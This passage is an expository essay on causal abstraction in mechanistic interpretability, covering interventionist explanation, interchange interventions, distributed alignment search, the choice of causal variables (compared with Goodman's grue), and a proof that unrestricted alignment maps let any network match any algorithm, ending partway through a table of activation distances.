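# Whether causal abstraction explanations of neural networks need privileged, natural variables

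## Causal explanation by intervention, and how it is applied to neural networks

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains and neural networks. For neural networks, it provides a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out. A network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, and no designer decided what each one represents. Causal abstraction turns the vague claim that a network "really" follows some short procedure into one that an experimenter can test by changing a quantity inside the network and seeing whether the output changes as the procedure predicts.

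The result of the check depends on which quantities the experimenter changes. These can be single neurons, weighted combinations of neurons, or much more complicated functions of them, and the possibilities are unlimited. Some philosophers hold that good explanations need privileged variables that mark real divisions in the world. Following David Lewis, they call the properties behind such variables natural. Others think the explainer's purposes, or the success of the resulting predictions, can settle which variables to use. The dispute is about whether causal abstraction needs natural variables, and it starts from an account of explanation that predates neural networks.

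### Explanation as an answer to what-if questions

That account is interventionism, which holds that a causal explanation consists of information about what would happen under interventions. James Woodward has done the most to develop it, in papers going back to 1979 and above all in his book *Making Things Happen*. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the book's central thesis is that the possibility of intervention and manipulation is essential to both causation and explanation.

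For interventionists, a variable C causes a variable E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. A variable here is a quantity that can take at least two values. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, explaining why E has its value also requires the actual value of C and a true generalisation that links C to E and correctly implies what E would have been had C been different. The idea that explanations answer such "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" is already present in Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997).

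The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Coulomb's law, together with the wire's shape and charge density, gives the strength of the field at any distance. The law also gives the field that would result if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. In Wesley Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills likewise do not explain the outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

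A generalisation can explain in this way even if it has exceptions, and it explains better when it holds under a wider range of changes. Hooke's law, according to which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, is accurate over some range but fails once the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds under a far wider range of changes and so can be used to answer more what-if questions, though it also fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

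Changing a variable shows what it causes only if the change meets certain conditions. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm. But if an experimenter sets the needle to match the current air pressure, the needle and the storm will still move together. Similarly, patients given a useless drug may recover because being given a drug has a placebo effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the conditions Woodward uses to exclude such cases. An intervention on X must completely replace X's usual causes. It must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses X, and it must not be caused by anything that does. It must also leave the outcome's other causes unchanged.

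No human has to perform the intervention, so the account also covers the moon's pull on the tides. Since the conditions include causal terms, the account cannot define causation in purely noncausal terms. Its defenders accept this, but claim that one can use causal facts about the intervention to discover a further causal fact, roughly as experimenters do.

### Causal models and the equality circuit

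To apply this to a computation, we need to describe the computation as a system of causes and effects. A causal model does this with a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. The variable no longer responds to its usual causes, but it still affects other variables in the same way as before.

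Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small circuit, M, that solves the hierarchical equality task. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and no if they match within only one. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both get a yes, and (A, B, C, C) gets a no. David Premack introduced the task in 1983, and psychologists have since used it to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons so far have not.

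Circuit M has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

The intervention that matters most for neural networks is the interchange intervention, which gives a variable, during a run on one input (the base), the value it takes on another input (the source). Let the base be (1,1,1,0) and the source (0,1,0,0), and carry B1 over from the source:

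| Run | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with B1 from the source | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, A1 and A2 are equal but B1 has the value that stands for a mismatch, a combination that no ordinary run of the circuit produces. Both original runs output 0 and the mixed run outputs 1, so a system cannot pass this test by copying the output of either original run.

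Observing inputs and outputs alone would not distinguish M from a rival circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, then checks whether the two comparisons agree. The two circuits give the same output on all sixteen inputs, since with zeros and ones both in effect check whether the number of ones is even. But carrying the rival's first comparison over from the same source to the same base leaves the output at 0, because A1 equals A3 in both. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulability makes the general point with systems of equations that fit exactly the same correlations but predict different results from an intervention. For an interventionist, the system that predicts those results correctly has the causal facts right.

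### When a network implements an algorithm

A neural network is a causal model too, though a large one. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each holds a number called its activation. To compute this number, a neuron multiplies the activations of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. The activations of a layer with sixteen neurons form a list of sixteen numbers, or equivalently, a point in a sixteen-dimensional space.

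Experimenters can read and set every activation in a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the causes at work in a network are fully known at the lowest level, where weights and activations account for everything it does. But people cannot follow an explanation in those terms, so they look for a simpler model that is still true to what happens inside the network.

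The plainest way for a network to implement M would be to have separate groups of neurons that do the work of B1 and B2. Constructive abstraction makes this precise. The researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups, and a function that reads the variable's value off the group's activations. Some neurons may belong to no group. The researcher can now intervene on a group of neurons, let the network run, and read off the values of the algorithm's variables. Or the researcher can first work out which intervention on the algorithm corresponds to the change, and then run the algorithm with that intervention. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if both routes always arrive at the same values. In symbols, with L for the network, H for the algorithm, τ for the reading-off function and ω for the matching of interventions:

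τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)), for every intervention i that ω covers.

The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues includes a hand-built network for which this works. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compute ReLU(A1 − A2) and ReLU(A2 − A1). Both hold 0 if the two inputs are equal, and one holds a positive number if they differ, so B1 is 1 exactly when the two neurons hold the same value. Two more neurons do the same for A3 and A4. The four neurons hold 0, 0, 1, 0 on the base input (1,1,1,0) and 0, 1, 0, 0 on the source (0,1,0,0). Copying the first two values from the source into the base run gives 0, 1, 1, 0, the pattern for two mismatching pairs. The rest of the network then treats the pairs as agreeing with each other, as M predicts.

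Trained networks seldom fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how closely they fit. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. By the definition in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a network unrelated to the algorithm scores around 0.5.

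A low score, however, may reflect the researcher's description of the network more than the network itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how with a network even smaller than the one above. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are

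H1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°
H2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

and it answers "true" if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above zero. It gets all four inputs right. The obvious algorithm stores the first input in a variable V1 and the second in V2, and answers "true" if both are 1.

Suppose a researcher matches V1 to H1 and carries V1 over from the source (1,1) to the base (0,1). The algorithm now has two ones and answers "true". In the network, H1 takes its source value of 0.60 while H2 stays at 0.94, so the final sum is −0.26 and the answer is "false". The match therefore fails. The researcher then rotates the plane of the two activations by −20°, which undoes the turn that the weights gave to the input and yields two new coordinates, Y1 and Y2, equal to x1 and x2. After Y1 is carried over from the source and the plane is rotated back, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, the final sum is 0.08, and the answer is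 "true". The network is the same in both attempts, and the first failed because V1 is spread across both neurons rather than held in H1 alone.

A redescription of this kind is a translation, meaning a one-to-one function from the states of a model to the states of a new set of variables, so no information is lost. Translations must satisfy the same sort of condition as constructive abstractions, namely that translating after an intervention gives the same result as intervening after translating. Every one-to-one redescription satisfies this condition if the right operations on the original system count as interventions. These operations can seem odd when described in terms of neurons. For example, setting Y1 in the small network requires shifting H1 and H2 together, by amounts that depend on their current values.

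Abstraction-under-translation combines these two ideas. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. To show this, a researcher first redescribes the activations using new variables, then groups those variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer this as their analysis of what it is to implement a computation, "relative to a suitable class" of translations, but they leave open which translations belong to that class.

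### Distributed alignment search

With two neurons, one can see the right rotation by looking at the weights. A real layer has hundreds of neurons or more, and earlier work used brute force, testing one hand-picked grouping of neurons after another. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, instead learns the translation by training, and the result is called the alignment map. "Distributed" refers to the idea, which Paul Smolensky defended in 1986, that networks hold concepts as patterns across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in several patterns.

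The researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as circuit M, and picks a layer of the trained network. They then decide how many dimensions of the rotated layer each variable may occupy. In a layer of sixteen neurons, they might assign four dimensions to B1 and four to B2. The remaining eight dimensions keep their base values during an intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a subspace for activity that does not affect the behaviour under study.

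Each training example contains a base input, one or more source inputs, a choice of variable to carry over, and the output that the algorithm gives after the exchange. Running M produces this output, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. For the base and source in the table above, with B1 carried over, the label is 1.

Training adjusts only the rotation and leaves the network's weights frozen. For each example, the computer runs the network on the base and source inputs, rotates both sets of activations, replaces the dimensions reserved for B1 in the base run with those from the source run, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish. It then compares the network's output with the label. Gradient descent, the method also used to train the network itself, adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the researcher stops training and measures interchange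 intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that were not used in training. A high score is evidence that the rotation captures something general about the network and does not merely fit the training examples.

The size of the subspace is fixed in each run, so finding a good size means repeating the whole procedure with different sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, avoided this repetition by learning the boundaries of each subspace together with the rotation during training.

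Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested the method on the hierarchical equality task itself. They trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples, with random vectors standing for the objects, until it made no mistakes, even on objects absent from its training data. Then they looked for M in the network. In the first layer, the best grouping of neurons found by brute-force search reached an accuracy of 0.60, and the arrangement of single neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The rotation itself reached 1.00 in a layer of sixteen neurons. Accuracy was lower in deeper layers, at most 0.67 in the second and roughly chance in the third.

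These scores are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so they measure fit rather than generalisation to new pairs. Overfitting is probably not a serious worry, though, because there were 640,000 training pairs and a rotation in sixteen dimensions has only 120 free parameters.

The team also tested an algorithm whose only internal variable stored the identity of the first object. It would solve the task just as well, but it scored at about chance as a description of the network. When they trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair's equality, to see whether that subspace contained a separate record of the first object, they again got chance. The network seemed to store whether the objects in a pair were equal without storing the objects' identities.

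A second experiment, on the language model BERT, gave a less clean result. The model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second again scored 1.00, in the ninth layer. But a further rotation split the entailment subspace into a part for each word, with scores of up to 0.98. The team interpreted the subspace as a data structure holding the two words rather than a representation of entailment, so the perfect score had not settled what the network was storing.

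The paper also tested the method on networks with random weights, which answered at chance. The search could not raise the accuracy of small random networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen-dimensional input. The paper treats these results as a sign that the method cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, which seems fair for networks of modest size. The results are less reassuring for large networks, which contained so many random mechanisms that the search found usable ones even with a plain rotation.

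In 2023 the natural lesson was that earlier work had looked at the wrong variables. The choice of neurons as a basis was arbitrary, so failing to find M among them proved little. But if there is no special reason to treat single neurons as the variables, it is not obvious that there is one for rotated neurons. The 2023 paper says that the method would also make sense for non-linear maps, as long as they were invertible and differentiable, and mentions only that they are harder to implement efficiently. By 2025, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* described the alignment map simply as a learnable, invertible function. Many researchers would allow only linear maps, because they accept the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces of their activations. A later proof shows that without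 any such limit, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm that solves its task. The definitions of translation and abstraction do not specify which alignment maps are allowed.

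## How a change of variables changes what counts as a cause

Some changes of variables, such as converting feet to inches, don't affect what causes what. But a change that mixes several variables together can turn a cause into something with no effects, even though the translation loses no information and both descriptions fit every ordinary run of the system. Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand.

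### Circuits M and M*

The example adds a second circuit, M*, for the hierarchical equality task. M* has the same four inputs and the same output C as circuit M, but different variables in between. D1, like B1, is 1 if A1 equals A2. M* computes D2 directly from all four inputs. D2 is 1 if the two pairs show the same relation, so it already holds the final answer. C copies D2, and no variable depends on D1.

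To translate M* into M, let B1 equal D1, and let B2 be 1 exactly when D1 equals D2. To translate back, let D1 equal B1, and let D2 be 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. The inputs and C stay the same. Neither translation loses information, because anyone who knows the final answer and whether the first pair matches can work out whether the second pair does.

B1 and D1 have the same value on all sixteen inputs, but intervening on them has different results. The table describes three runs on the earlier base input, (1,1,1,0), each in both sets of variables:

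| Run on (1,1,1,0) | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 set to 0 in M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D1 set to 0 in M* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting B1 to 0 changes C from 0 to 1, as the interchange intervention on M did. Setting D1 to 0 leaves D2 at 0, and C stays at 0. Changing D1 doesn't affect C on any other input either, because there is no path from D1 to C. So B1 is a cause of the answer by the interventionist test, and D1 is not.

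The reason is that B1 and D1 belong to different variable sets. Changing B1 alone means holding B2 fixed, while changing D1 alone means holding D2 fixed. It is impossible to do both at once, since any two of B1, B2 and D2 determine the third. Under Woodward's definition, which the philosopher Eberhardt quotes, x is a direct cause of z "with respect to some variable set V" if some intervention on x would change z while interventions hold every other variable in V fixed. Replacing B2 with D2 changes V, and so changes which variable must stay fixed.

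Someone who works only with M* can still reproduce the intervention on B1, but it takes two steps. Setting B1 to 0 must leave B2 to do its usual job of recording whether A3 equals A4. D2 is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2, so with B1 at 0, D2 has to be 1 exactly when B2 is 0. The operation therefore fixes D1 at 0 and replaces D2's function with "A3 differs from A4". On our input A3 and A4 do differ, so D2 becomes 1, C copies it, and the result matches the second row of the table. (The paper prints 1 as the value of D1, but that value belongs to setting B1 to 1, which requires "A3 equals A4" for D2.)

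Reproducing the D1 intervention in M is just as awkward. B1 has to be set to 0, and B2 to the opposite of the correct answer to the whole task, which depends on all four inputs. So intervening on a single variable in either circuit is a compound operation in the other.

The compound operation can also depend on earlier interventions. If an experimenter has already fixed B2, D2 must take a constant value instead of responding to A3 and A4. Geiger and colleagues need this refinement so that interventions on B1 and B2 give the same result in either order.

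M* implements M if the compound operation counts as an intervention, but Geiger and colleagues worry that such operations may be "unnatural, complex, or otherwise inapt". Accepting them as interventions means that a circuit in which nothing depends on D1 still counts as using the first pair's equality to reach its answer. It also makes it hard to say what in M* represents that equality. Geiger and colleagues think the representation cannot simply be a set of the circuit's states, and that we have to look to the operation that would make the circuit represent the equality.

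### Grue and its causal version

The puzzle resembles one that Nelson Goodman raised in 1955 about learning from experience. *Counterfactuals and Grue* defines an object as grue if it is either green and observed or blue and unobserved. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and therefore also grue. We conclude that unobserved emeralds are green, not that they are grue, which would make them blue. Goodman asked what justifies this choice, given that the evidence fits both conclusions.

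"Grue" looks like a contrived mixture of green and blue because we start from green and blue. Suppose we call an object bleen if it is either blue and observed or green and unobserved. To someone who starts from grue and bleen, "green" is the contrived term, since a green object is either grue and observed or bleen and unobserved. The definitions are equally complicated in both directions, as they are for M and M*.

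*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren 2021) examines a popular answer based on counterfactuals. An observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. Interventionists rely on claims of this kind, and the trouble with M and M* arises for them too. We get this result by changing whether anyone observes the emerald while holding its colour fixed. Someone who treated grue and bleen as the basic properties would hold its grueness fixed instead, and conclude that the emerald would have been blue.

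Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, made a similar point about causal variables with two particles on a line, whose positions P1 and P2 don't influence each other. We could also describe the particles with U = 2P1 + P2 and W = P1 + 2P2, which together determine the positions. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so U is 7 and W is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes U to 3 and W to 6, which is an action on both new variables. But setting U to 4 and leaving W alone moves the first particle to 0 and the second to 4, which is an action on both positions.

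Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of other variables plus an error term. In matrix form, such a system is x = Kx + e. If T is any invertible matrix and y = Tx, then y = (TKT⁻¹)y + Te, which is also linear but usually has different arrows between the variables. Eberhardt points out that K and TKT⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether the system settles into an equilibrium. Whether it settles therefore doesn't depend on which variables describe it, and can't be used to identify the right ones.

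The causal puzzle is less severe than Goodman's in one respect. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" conflict about unobserved emeralds, so at most one is right. Translated causal models never conflict in this way, as long as we specify exactly what an operation does to the system. M and M* both imply that fixing D1 at 0 and making D2 "A3 differs from A4" yields a 1 on our input. This operation changes one variable in one model and two in the other.

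### What could favour one set of variables

We can choose the variables that experimenters can intervene on only if we already know which actions are interventions on which variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that a causal model's predictions connect to real outcomes only once we have settled this. An action that counts as an intervention on a treatment presumably has to change the treatment and leave other aspects of the situation alone. In the circuits, the question is whether those other aspects include B2 or D2.

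In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) describe a circularity in defining causes through interventions, because checking that an action intervenes on only one variable already requires a causal model. They imagine a box with several knobs and a display for each of several voltages. With luck, someone who opens the box and follows the wires can see that a given knob acts on a given voltage. In a second box, the knobs move connected arms and hinges that can shift in only four independent ways. Four numbers describe their position, but various combinations of angles and hinge positions could serve as those numbers. Which of the numbers a knob changes depends on the combination chosen, so even opening the box may not show which variable the knob intervenes on.

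Their solution starts from a set of elementary actions and defines the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism of a single variable. For a circuit built from separate gates, overriding one gate is a plausible elementary action. On that basis, B1 is a cause of the answer in a device wired like M, and D1 is not a cause in a device wired like M*. This breaks the symmetry, but it relies on a judgement about actions that does not come from the translation. For neural networks, the equivalent would be to treat setting a single neuron as elementary, but that would miss variables spread across several neurons, as in the two-neuron network above.

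Location seems to help pick out the right variables for the particles. P1 and P2 belong to separate regions of space, while changing U alone requires coordinated changes in both regions at the same moment. Spirtes observes that no reliable mechanism could produce this, since it would need a signal faster than light. He concedes that this might make the positions the right variables in his example, but denies that it helps with most causal inquiry. Predictions about an intervention hold even if the intervention happened by accident, and many variables, such as inflation and GDP, do not occupy separate regions. Location would not help much with a neural network either, because an experimenter can overwrite a whole layer of activations in one step.

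Statistical independence is more promising. If the two positions are independent and each has a variance of 1, then U and W have a covariance of 4 and a correlation of 0.8. Yet neither causes the other, and they have no hidden common cause. Causal inference usually assumes that correlations have causes, so an unexplained correlation suggests that the variables are mixtures of others.

This clue does not always lead to a single answer. Spirtes shows that in linear systems with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, infinitely many translations remove such correlations. In his example, P1 + P2 and P1 − P2 are as independent of each other as the positions are. Non-Gaussian distributions carry more information, and Casini, Moneta and Capasso use it in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* to look for ill-defined variables by breaking data into independent components. In the circuits,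 independence also fails to decide between the two pairs of variables, because if all sixteen inputs are equally common, B1 and B2 are independent of each other, and so are D1 and D2.

The remaining reason to prefer M is simplicity, but it is a weak one. Spirtes finds that mixing variables tends to produce more arrows, extra correlations and even loops. For example, if A causes B and nothing else connects them, replacing them with 2A + B and A + 2B can produce two variables that each depend on the other once the system is in equilibrium. Such graphs are harder to infer from data, and for the most general kind he knew of no provably reliable method. Someone who wants to discover causes therefore has a practical reason to avoid these mixtures. But M is not simpler by every measure. It has six arrows and M* has seven, but removing the idle D1 would leave M* with five. M* would then look simpler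 by number of arrows or variables, though M would still look simpler if we wanted functions with only two inputs.

### Relative and arbitrary causal claims

People often treat three questions about such examples as one: whether causal claims are relative to a choice of variables, whether that relativity makes them arbitrary, and whether only natural variables could prevent this.

The circuits show that what counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables. B1 and D1 are the same function of the inputs, but whether that function counts as a cause of C depends on which other variable it is paired with. Measuring more undisturbed runs could not change this, because the circuits match on all of them.

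Causal claims can depend on the choice of variables without being arbitrary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider a person who divides each day between work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The four amounts must add up to 24 hours, so nobody can increase exercise and leave the other three alone. Whether an extra hour of exercise improves this person's health therefore has no definite answer until we say where the hour comes from. Once we say whether it comes out of work or out of sleep, the answer depends on the person's body and not on anyone's choice of words. Similarly, once we have chosen M or M* and said what its variables stand for in the device, the effect of an intervention is a matter of fact that we could get wrong.

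A causal claim becomes indefinite if we don't specify how a variable is changed. Spirtes describes two unconnected yes-or-no variables, and a third that records only whether they are the same. An experimenter can change the third by flipping either of the other two, and neither way is more natural. If the model contains only the third variable, "setting it" could mean either operation. Total cholesterol raises the same problem in medicine. It is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart attacks, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents them, so the effect of changing the total depends on which kind changed. Spirtes warns that a randomised experiment would not reveal the ambiguity.

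The dispute over natural variables starts with how to choose between complete sets of variables. If every choice is equally good, then explaining a circuit's answer by the equality of the first pair tells us something true relative to M, but gives us no reason to think in terms of M. Woodward offers criteria for choosing variables based on the aims of causal explanation, while L. R. Franklin-Hall objects that interventionism cannot justify the choices it needs. Others follow Lewis and appeal to natural properties.

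But the constraint on variables need not be Lewis's. In some cases, the wiring of a device, the actions available to an experimenter or the statistics of a population can favour one set of variables without a general theory of which properties are natural. It is also unclear whether such a theory would choose between M and M*. D2 does not seem contrived in the way that "grue" does to almost everyone. It records whether two pairs show the same relation, which is the question posed in the task, and it seems no less natural than B2, which records whether two objects are the same. If M describes a particular device better, the more likely reason is that the device computes its answer from the two separate comparisons.

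## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

M and M* are two descriptions of one small circuit. A neural network allows vastly more descriptions, because its activations are real numbers and a translation can rearrange them in any one-to-one way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow every such translation, then under a few further conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it, which leaves the definition of implementation nearly empty.

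This is a triviality argument, like those Hilary Putnam and John Searle made about physical objects and computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that it applies to their analysis of implementation if nothing limits the translations.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Under the five assumptions of Theorem 1, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction-under-translation of any network, where the abstraction meets two restrictions. The translation must work one layer at a time, so it can't mix activations from different layers. Interventions may only set a variable to values it takes in some run of the system, as interchange interventions do.

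The first assumption is that the inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Sentences and digital images are countable, but lists of arbitrary real numbers are not. The second assumption is that no layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.

The third assumption is that every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some pattern of activations in the layer must make that answer the network's single top output, though no input has to produce that pattern. Fourth, the algorithm has to fit inside the network. Each of its variables needs its own neuron, the neurons have to follow the order in which the algorithm computes its variables, and every layer needs at least one spare neuron. Finally, the network must give the right answer on every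 input.

The last assumption is unavoidable. If an interchange intervention replaces a variable's value with its value from the same input, nothing changes, so the network gives its usual answer while the algorithm predicts the correct one. A network that gets any input wrong therefore fails this intervention. Given the other four assumptions, a network implements an algorithm exactly when it solves the algorithm's task. Two networks that give the same correct answers would then implement the same algorithms, however differently they work inside, provided that both are large enough. Researchers adopted interventions to learn more than they could from inputs and outputs alone, which they can't do unless they limit the translations.

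### A version with four inputs

A toy example shows how the proof works. The input is two bits, a and b, and the correct answer is a. The network has two hidden neurons, H1 = a and H2 = b, and outputs 1 if H1 is above 0.5. It does not use H2.

Another algorithm reaches the same answer indirectly. Its only intermediate variable, V, is 1 if a equals b and 0 otherwise. The algorithm outputs 1 if V equals b and 0 otherwise. It is correct on all four inputs, but it seems a bad description of the network, which never compares the two bits.

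To match them, we number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4. The translation replaces H1 and H2 with new coordinates Y1 and Y2, which both equal the input's number on each ordinary run. For example, input 2 produces the activations (0, 1), which become (2, 2). We assign V to Y1. Y1 determines V, which is 1 when Y1 is 1 or 4 and 0 when Y1 is 2 or 3. Y2 is the spare coordinate and still identifies the whole input.

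An interchange intervention takes Y1 from the source and Y2 from the base. If the source is 00 and the base is 01, the result is the pair (1, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm has V = 1 from the source and b = 1 from the base, so it outputs 1. We therefore let (1, 2) stand for activations for which the network outputs 1, say H1 = 2 and H2 = 1. The network's output then matches the algorithm's, even though the network outputs 0 on both original inputs.

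The algorithm's predictions for all combinations are as follows:

| Base | V from 00 | V from 01 | V from 10 | V from 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four entries on the diagonal are ordinary runs, which the network already gets right. Each of the other twelve needs its own pattern of activations. We can use H1 = 2 for the six where the output should be 1 and H1 = −1 for the six where it should be 0, with a different value of H2 each time. Interchange intervention accuracy is now 1.

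Whoever built the map worked out the algorithm's answer for each pair of inputs, then picked activations that make the network give that answer. The network has not computed anything from V. The example still satisfies the definition, which requires only that a suitable translation exist.

The trick would fail if the network had discarded b. If H2 were always 0, the inputs 00 and 01 would produce identical activations, so no translation could map them to the opposite answers required in the first two rows of the table.

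### The general proof

Sutter and colleagues extend this construction to deeper networks and larger algorithms by working from the input layer to the output layer. After each layer, they make sure that every variable assigned to it can be read off its own coordinate, that the spare coordinates preserve the values of all earlier variables, and that the rest of the network still leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, whatever interventions came before.

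In a layer with no variables, they leave the activations alone. In a layer that holds a variable, they give each activation pattern that can arise there, through ordinary runs or earlier interventions, its own number in every coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs, and therefore countably many patterns, but uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate by itself then identifies the complete pattern, as Y1 and Y2 did in the toy example.

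Interventions in the layer combine coordinates from different runs. These combinations are also countable, and each determines the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, at least one activation pattern makes the network give that answer. Since a network's output probabilities vary continuously with its activations, every pattern close enough to this one gives the same answer. There are uncountably many such patterns, so each combination can be assigned one that is not already in use.

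The remaining step is to define the map on activations that no run or intervention reaches. The paper does this with a loop that may never end when the sets are infinite. The proof still holds, because the two sides have the same number of leftover points, so these can be matched one-to-one.

The argument doesn't require the map to be continuous, but adding a smoothness requirement wouldn't block it if the number of inputs is finite. In a space of two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can send any finite set of points to any other set of the same size. A smooth version of the toy map would match the original at the same sixteen points and bend the plane between them.

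### Experiments on small networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but gives no method of finding one by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search adds neurons to each variable's group one at a time. The orthogonal map, which distributed alignment search normally trains, is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The third map is a reversible network. It splits the activations into two halves, adds a function of the second half to the first, and then adds a function of the new first half to the second. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original activations, so the map stays one-to-one even if the functions are complicated. Adding layers or widening them makes the map more flexible.

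They tested the maps on the hierarchical equality task from the original study. The network was a perceptron with three hidden layers of sixteen neurons each. Each object was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. After training on about a million examples, the network was over 99 per cent accurate. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and measured its accuracy on 10,000 new ones.

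With orthogonal maps, M matched the early layers much better than the third, as in the 2023 study. An algorithm with a variable for only the first pair showed the same pattern. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, both algorithms matched every layer almost perfectly. The 2023 result now seems to show where a rotation can recover the two equalities, although it had first seemed to show where the network stores them.

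The team also applied the maps to perceptrons before training and at various stages during it. The most flexible map exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. As training went on, simpler maps also did better, which suggests that training makes the variables easier to extract. The accuracy of a sufficiently flexible map barely reflects that change, because it is high from the start.

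A further experiment is more telling because the team trained each network to use a chosen algorithm. The task uses three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does too. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and returns yes if either check succeeds. A second algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and returns yes if both checks succeed. The team trained a perceptron to keep the first algorithm's variables in fixed groups of neurons in its second layer. In that layer, the first algorithm scored perfectly with identity and orthogonal maps, while the second scored about 0.75. With the reversible network as the map, the difference almost disappeared. When the team instead trained a perceptron to use the second algorithm, that algorithm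 scored perfectly and the first scored about 0.65, but both scored perfectly with the reversible network.

The algorithm that stores only the first object's identity had already failed in the 2023 study, and it failed again even with the flexible maps. In the trained perceptron it scored near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, although the theorem would lead us to expect a perfect match. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reversible network. The map never exceeded 55 per cent even on the interventions used to train it. When they cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, it scored over 99 per cent on that set by memorising the answers.

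They also checked whether the perceptron had simply lost the first object's identity. Among 1.28 million inputs, in each of ten repetitions, no two produced the same activations. The distances between activations had changed a great deal, however. The table gives the smallest distances they found between two inputs that agree on both equalities, and between two that differ on at least one:

| Layer | Same equalities | Different equalities |
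|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| First hidden layer | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Third hidden layer | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

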